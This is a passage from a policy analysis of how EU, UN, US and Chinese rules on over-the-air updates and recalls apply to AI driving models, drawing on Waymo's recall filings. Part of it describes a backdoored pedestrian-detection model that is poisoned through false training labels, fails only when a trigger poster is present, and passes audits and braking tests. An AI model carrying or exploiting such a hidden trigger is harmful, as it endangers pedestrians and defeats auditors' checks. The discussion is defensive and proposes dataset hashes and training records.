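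### The EU AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for high-risk AI, including data governance and protection against data poisoning. Most of these requirements don't apply directly to AI in vehicles, such as a model that controls emergency braking, because vehicles already have their own approval rules.

Instead, the Act amended EU vehicle law. When the Commission writes certain new vehicle rules on AI that serves as a safety component, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include, where appropriate, measures against manipulated training data and manipulated pretrained models. The example carmaker doesn't have to meet the requirements until they appear in a vehicle rule. The UN group's catalogue of risks also refers to the AI Act, so some of the Act's ideas could enter vehicle audits through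 the catalogue.

The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including duties to handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates. Most of its requirements apply from December 2027. The Act excludes products that fall under the EU's general safety regulation for vehicles, so it doesn't cover a type-approved car or its built-in camera computer. It could cover a diagnostic device that a driver buys separately and plugs into the car.

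### How far the rules reach into training

The requirements are clearest about how updates are delivered. Regulation No. 156 covers identifying the update, selecting the cars, protecting the package, installing it and notifying the user. An auditor can check each requirement against a record or a test on a vehicle.

The rules are also reasonably clear for finished weights. Paragraph 7.1.3.1 requires protection against manipulation before the update process begins. That would cover an intruder swapping the converted weights in storage, and it gives an authority grounds to ask how the carmaker protects its conversion platform. Paragraph 7.1.3.3 covers testing, but it refers to "software functionality and code" and sets no minimum for test data or tester independence.

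The case is weaker for clips and labels. A carmaker could argue that false labels don't manipulate an update, because no update exists yet when someone changes the labels. An authority could reply that Regulation No. 155 covers development and suppliers, and that a poisoned dataset endangers the vehicle as much as a stolen key. The authority's reading makes more sense for safety. But the regulation's list of threats to servers covers only servers connected with vehicles in the field, and a training server may never communicate with a car.

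Carmakers usually comply with Regulation No. 155 by following ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard that the Vehicle Certification Agency says the regulation maps closely onto. This may widen the gap, because the standard's scope excludes the storage used for AI training. An auditor working from the standard might not notice if a carmaker's risk assessment left out that storage too.

Another EU law, the NIS2 directive on network security, requires larger vehicle manufacturers to manage risks to their own systems and supply chains. Those duties can extend to the cloud storage that holds the clips. But they concern the company's security in general and don't require anyone to check whether a particular set of labels taught a model to ignore pedestrians.

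Under the current rules, the example carmaker could pass its audits with a poisoned version 9. Every hash in the register would match, the model would pass its braking tests as long as the trigger was absent, and each owner would receive a correct notice. The carmaker could close part of this gap without waiting for new rules by listing the training storage and the labelling contractor in its risk assessment under No. 155. It could also add the dataset's hash and the signed training record to the release file that No. 156 already requires, so that an auditor who picked version 9 could trace it back to its training clips.

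## Meeting the rules in the United States and China

American carmakers certify their own vehicles and update them without prior approval, so no auditor in the United States would ask for that release file before version 9 went out. The government acts afterwards if a car proves dangerous. China requires carmakers to file updates in advance and to get approval for some of them. It also uses recalls.

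### Self-certification and recalls in the US

Congress set up the American system in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. NHTSA writes safety standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet them. The agency buys some cars to test, but it doesn't approve models before sale or updates before release. The example carmaker could send version 9 to all its cars in the United States without telling anyone. However, the law forbids manufacturers from knowingly disabling equipment that a standard requires, including through an update.

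Carmakers don't yet have to meet a federal standard for how well their cars detect pedestrians. In 2024, NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which covers automatic emergency braking, and gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply. Its pedestrian tests take place in darkness as well as daylight, so they would at least partly check for the weakness that version 9 is meant to fix.

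Until then, regulators rely mainly on recall law. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety-related defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days, notify owners within 60 days of that report and repair the cars free of charge. These duties come from federal statutes and regulations, as NHTSA's *Supporting Statement Part A* notes. They still apply when the manufacturer fixes the defect wirelessly overnight, and the report it files is public.

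The five days start when the company decides that it has a defect, which gives it some control over the timing. A federal court held in 1983 that a manufacturer can't escape its duties by declining to reach a conclusion, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is still investigating or stalling. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, or driver assistance that steers and controls speed at the same time. That requirement doesn't cover emergency braking alone, so the agency might learn of a crash in one of the example cars only through a complaint.

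### NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance

NHTSA's main document on vehicle security is *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles*, last updated in 2022. The agency advises carmakers to protect the integrity of wireless updates, the servers that hold them and the whole update process, and to plan for compromised servers and dishonest insiders. It also lists attacks on sensors, including altered road signs and inputs that make a machine-learning system detect things that aren't there. The document doesn't discuss how companies should protect their training data.

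The guidance is voluntary, so NHTSA can't fine a carmaker just for ignoring it. Recall law still gives the guidance some indirect force, because a security weakness can be a safety defect. In 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek staged an attack in which they took control of a moving Jeep over the internet. Nobody was hurt, but Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

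Given that precedent, if the example carmaker found that a poisoned version 9 ignored pedestrians beside a certain printed poster, it would be unwise to wait for a collision before reporting the problem. In a lawsuit, an injured person's lawyers could also cite the guidance as a description of what a careful company would have done.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recall filings are the fullest public record of how recall law works for AI-driven vehicles. The company filed six recalls of its driving software between February 2024 and June 2026. The first, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), concerns a towed truck, and the last, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), concerns motorway construction zones.

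| Filed | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Wrongly predicted the path of a pickup towed at an angle | Software, 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 |
| June 2024 | 672 | Could hit poles standing within the road | Software and maps, complete by 6 June 2024 |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Software, 7 November to 26 December 2024 |
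| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on before a school bus had withdrawn its stop signal | Software, 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but might not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Limits on where and when the cars drive, from 20 April 2026, with a final remedy still in development |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed into motorway construction zones | A halt to some motorway driving, then software, 16 to 29 June 2026 |

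In the first four cases, Waymo had updated every car before it filed, so each recall publicly documented a finished repair. Waymo owns all the vehicles and had no other owners to notify, whereas the example carmaker would have to write to its customers.

Cars in the same fleet can repeat a mistake. In Phoenix, a Waymo car hit a towed pickup that was facing backwards and sticking out into the next lane. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo began sending out a fix nine days later.

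The pole collision described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) required four conditions at once: the pole stood inside the road's boundaries with no hard edge marked on the map, the perception system gave it a low damage score, it was in the car's path, and nothing else nearby could prompt the car to steer away. Waymo changed both the software and the map. A carmaker that recorded only its model version could not tell which of its cars had both changes.

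The school-bus recall is the most useful of the six for anyone who retrains models, because an update caused the fault. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had worked without this problem. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Nothing in the filing suggests that Waymo had changed the older feature.

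Waymo deployed that release widely in mid-September. The first known incident came on 22 September, and police issued 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. Engineers found the cause in October, and a company committee decided on 30 October to send out a fix outside the normal schedule. No collisions had occurred when Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, two weeks after the last car had received the fix.

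The recall over chains and gates took far longer. In May 2024, NHTSA asked Waymo about seven collisions, the earliest from December 2022. Waymo was already working on the problem. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) adds nine more collisions, the last in December 2024. The final software release took seven weeks to reach the whole fleet, and Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four months after that. Anyone relying on recall filings would have learned of the fault about 29 months after the first collision on NHTSA's list.

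Waymo had no software fix ready for flooded roads. On the day an empty car drove into high water, it changed its weather controls and maps to keep cars away from roads likely to flood, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A taxi operator can restrict its cars this way at once, whereas a carmaker can't keep 400,000 owners off the road when it rains. The carmaker could, however, switch off a function in certain conditions and warn the driver.

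### Did the fixes work?

Two of these remedies have since come into question. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the school-bus fix, covering 2,895 vehicles, and found that most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo completed the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. However, the period before the update was about two months and the period after it almost a year. Most incidents could therefore have come after the update even if it had halved their rate, though that would still be a weak fix. To compare the rates, NHTSA needs the number of school buses the cars met in each period, which the inquiry may produce.

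The construction-zone remedy has a similar history. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped motorway driving, updated the software to recognise the zones and slow down in them, and resumed public motorway rides in Phoenix on 29 July. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars had eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. The new incidents may have a different cause from the old ones, but that difference matters little to road crews.

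California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's motorways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo halted motorway trips nationwide and filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, but had no final remedy. It filed a second recall the same day, after one of its cars followed a police officer's directions, lost sight of the officer and was in a collision. Waymo had finished the update for the second recall on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

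California could act so quickly because driverless cars need a state permit there. The federal government has no equivalent permit for ordinary cars. NHTSA can order a recall, but it has to investigate first and the manufacturer can contest the result.

### The November 2026 recall summit

NHTSA held RecallsNext, a meeting on the future of recalls, in early November 2026. According to *美国NHTSA推进车辆召回机制改革，将OTA升级作为提升修复率核心路径* (2026), a report from the Chinese car news service 网通社, the agency counted almost 900 recalls in 2025, affecting more than 29 million vehicles, and about four in ten owners gave inconvenience as a main reason for not getting a repair. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said wireless repairs usually reach a high share of cars. He said the agency regulates them like any other recall but is looking at more flexible ways to notify owners. Participants also discussed how wireless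 recalls should work for automated vehicles. NHTSA invited public comments until 5 December.

Some recalled cars still need a workshop repair. On 5 November, NHTSA announced $1.5 million to help states improve recall notices (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *NHTSA funding could help truck owners catch safety recalls sooner*). The states would put recall information in vehicle registration renewals. Morrison said notices from state motor vehicle departments sometimes produce two or three times the repair rate that carmakers achieve alone.

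There is a good case for more flexible notices, because a letter about a repair that the car installed three weeks ago is of little use to its owner and may lead people to ignore recall letters. NHTSA (2025) had already proposed electronic notification, which would apply to recalls filed at least a year after a final rule.

NHTSA shouldn't relax its requirement for public defect reports. Without the chronology Waymo had to file, outsiders wouldn't know that a change in prediction software made its cars pass school buses. Other companies can now add that scenario to their own tests.

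### The Commerce Department's rule on Chinese and Russian software

The US Commerce Department published a rule in January 2025 that bars the import and sale of passenger vehicles containing certain software from companies owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction of China or Russia, regardless of the software's quality. The software ban starts with model year 2027, so it already affects new cars, and a ban on communications hardware follows with model year 2030. Manufacturers must declare that they comply and keep records to support the declaration.

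The rule covers software that directly enables the car's external communications or an automated driving system. Driver assistance doesn't count as automated driving because a human supervises it. In the example car, the gateway's connection software is covered, but the pedestrian model probably isn't. The same model would be covered if the carmaker used it in a self-driving taxi.

Updates matter because they can end an exemption for older software. A carmaker may keep using software from before 17 March 2026, provided that no company linked to China or Russia maintains or alters it after that date. Suppose a supplier in Shanghai wrote the gateway's connection software in 2024. The carmaker can keep selling cars with it, but if the same supplier patches a security hole in 2027, the patched software loses the exemption. The carmaker would have to find someone else to write the patch, and the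 hole would stay open in the meantime. A Western carmaker's own engineering subsidiary in China can cause the same problem, because it is subject to Chinese jurisdiction.

The definition of covered software doesn't mention model weights, but on a plain reading it includes them, because the car's main computer runs them and a driverless car can't drive without them. It is less clear whether a carmaker can use a freely published Chinese model that it has retrained. The rule exempts open-source software, but it defines this as software whose human-readable source code is available, and weights aren't readable in that sense. The exemption also ends if a company modifies the software for its own products and doesn't share the result, which is what a carmaker would normally do. A cautious company would start from non-Chinese weights for any self-driving vehicle.

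The rule may not apply to a Chinese contractor who labels pedestrians in video clips, because the contractor supplies data and no software. False labels could still do as much damage as altered code. The training records described earlier would let the carmaker answer questions about its weights, code and labels.

### China's notices and standards

China approves vehicle types before sale, as Europe does. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles approvals and updates, and the State Administration for Market Regulation handles recalls. In February 2025 the two agencies issued a joint notice on connected cars that covers approval, recalls and wireless updates. Carmakers must file updates with the ministry before releasing them, and must also file a recall plan with the market regulator if an update corrects a defect.

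How much the ministry wants to see depends on what the update changes. The categories go back to a filing notice of April 2022:

| What the update does | What the carmaker needs before release |
|---|---|
| Leaves safety, emissions, energy use and theft protection unchanged | A filing |
| Changes performance in one of those areas | A filing with evidence that the car still meets the rules |
| Changes a technical parameter listed in the car's approval | A change to the approval as well |
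| Adds or changes automated driving at level 3 or above | The ministry's approval |
| Corrects a safety defect | A recall plan filed with the market regulator, in addition to any of the above |

A filing only requires the carmaker to submit its information before proceeding, while an approval also requires the ministry to agree. The filing still gives officials a dated description of the update, which they can compare with what the cars later do.

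A further notice, which the two agencies published for comment in August 2025, addresses two common practices in the Chinese market. Companies release unfinished driving software and let customers find the faults, so the notice tells them not to send customers versions that they haven't fully tested. It also tells them not to use routine updates to conceal defects or avoid their responsibilities. A ban on "insufficient" testing is hard to enforce without a definition of sufficient testing, so enforcement will depend largely on which records officials ask for after an accident.

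China's mandatory national standard GB 44496-2024 sets the technical requirements for software updates. It has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026, and already approved types have until 2028. It follows UN Regulation No. 156 closely but gives the people in the car more protection. The user has to confirm a wireless update before it starts, instead of just being informed, and the car must not stop people from unlocking the doors from inside during installation.

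GB 47955-2026, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets safety requirements for driver assistance that steers and controls speed at the same time. The draft published in September 2025 called for tests on tracks and public roads, and for monitoring whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road. Emergency braking alone isn't this kind of system, but if the example car also has motorway assistance that uses the pedestrian model's detections, retraining the model could change results that the carmaker needs under the standard.

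### Version 9 in both countries

If the carmaker sells the same car in both markets and has finished testing version 9, its obligations depend on what it has learned about version 8.

| Situation | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Version 9 is an ordinary improvement | Release it without approval | File it with test evidence, and change the approval first if a listed parameter changes |
| Version 9 corrects a safety defect in version 8 | Report the defect, notify owners and track the repair | File a recall plan as well as the update |
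| Version 9 proves dangerous and version 8 returns as release 10 | Report the defect in version 9 | File a recall plan, and file release 10 |
| The model drives a taxi by itself | Get any state permits and comply with the Commerce rule | Get the ministry's approval |

The hard choice is between the first two rows. In the earlier example, version 8's weakness at night leads to a collision every ten days across the fleet. The carmaker could argue that emergency braking is a backup, that drivers are responsible for watching the road, and that every system fails to detect some people. NHTSA could answer that the company has found a repeated failure in particular conditions, knows that people are being hit, and has a repair. I think the agency has the better argument at that collision rate, and the carmaker would be rash to rely on its own. If its engineers call version 9 urgent in their notes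 while its lawyers call it an improvement, a court will pay more attention to the notes.

The carmaker would need much of the same evidence in both countries: the comparison with version 8, the braking tests on each camera computer and the hash of each package. It needs this evidence before release in China and if something goes wrong in the US. It makes sense to prepare one file for both countries.

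A carmaker may be unable to use the same model in both markets. Chinese data rules restrict the export of road images that show faces and number plates, so clips recorded in China may have to stay there. If the carmaker retrains the model in China for local streets, the Commerce rule could keep that version out of American robotaxis. The company would then have two models with separate datasets, tests and records, and would have to check each for faults found in the other.

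### Checking first or holding makers liable later

The best argument for checking updates before release is that a wireless update changes every car within days, and pedestrians never agreed to test it. An outside reviewer with no launch date to meet can ask for the comparison that the developers skipped. This might have helped with Waymo's August 2025 release. A reviewer who asked how the new predictions affected behaviour around school buses could have exposed the fault before September. But the reviewer would have had to think of school buses, and Waymo's own testers evidently hadn't caught the problem.

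Holding companies liable after a fault, instead of reviewing updates in advance, lets them start fixes sooner. Waymo began fixing the pole fault eight days after the collision. With the six-week review assumed earlier for a European extension, that fix would have started in July instead of May. Liability also covers faults that nobody thought to test for, while a company that has passed an official test may be tempted to do nothing more.

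Wireless repair weakens that incentive. If a workshop visit costs $100 per car, recalling 400,000 cars costs $40 million, and a carmaker will spend a good deal on testing to avoid it. Sending a corrected file costs far less, though a carmaker that releases a poor model still risks lawsuits and bad publicity.

Crash statistics can't show whether the US or China has better update rules, because the two countries also differ in their roads, traffic and accident reporting. Individual cases are more informative, and they are evidence against relying on either country's method alone. China had approved Xiaomi's SU7 before sale, but in September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 of the cars because their motorway assistance could fail to recognise or handle extreme situations, and fixed them with a wireless update. In the US, Waymo's filings show quick repairs but also a 29-month wait for a public report.

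For a model that controls the brakes, the Chinese filing with test evidence seems the better starting point, as long as carmakers can release urgent fixes on the day they file. It adds little work for a careful carmaker, which should already have the evidence. The American defect report is worth adding because the public and other manufacturers can learn from it what went wrong.

Regulators in both countries mostly count the cars that received a repair, and neither country's system reliably checks whether the repair worked. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes NHTSA's goal as a 100% repair rate for every recall. Waymo had updated every car covered by its school-bus recall before it filed the recall, and NHTSA opened its inquiry into the result almost a year later. NHTSA could instead require manufacturers to report, three months after any software recall, how often the fault occurred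 per million miles before and after the update.
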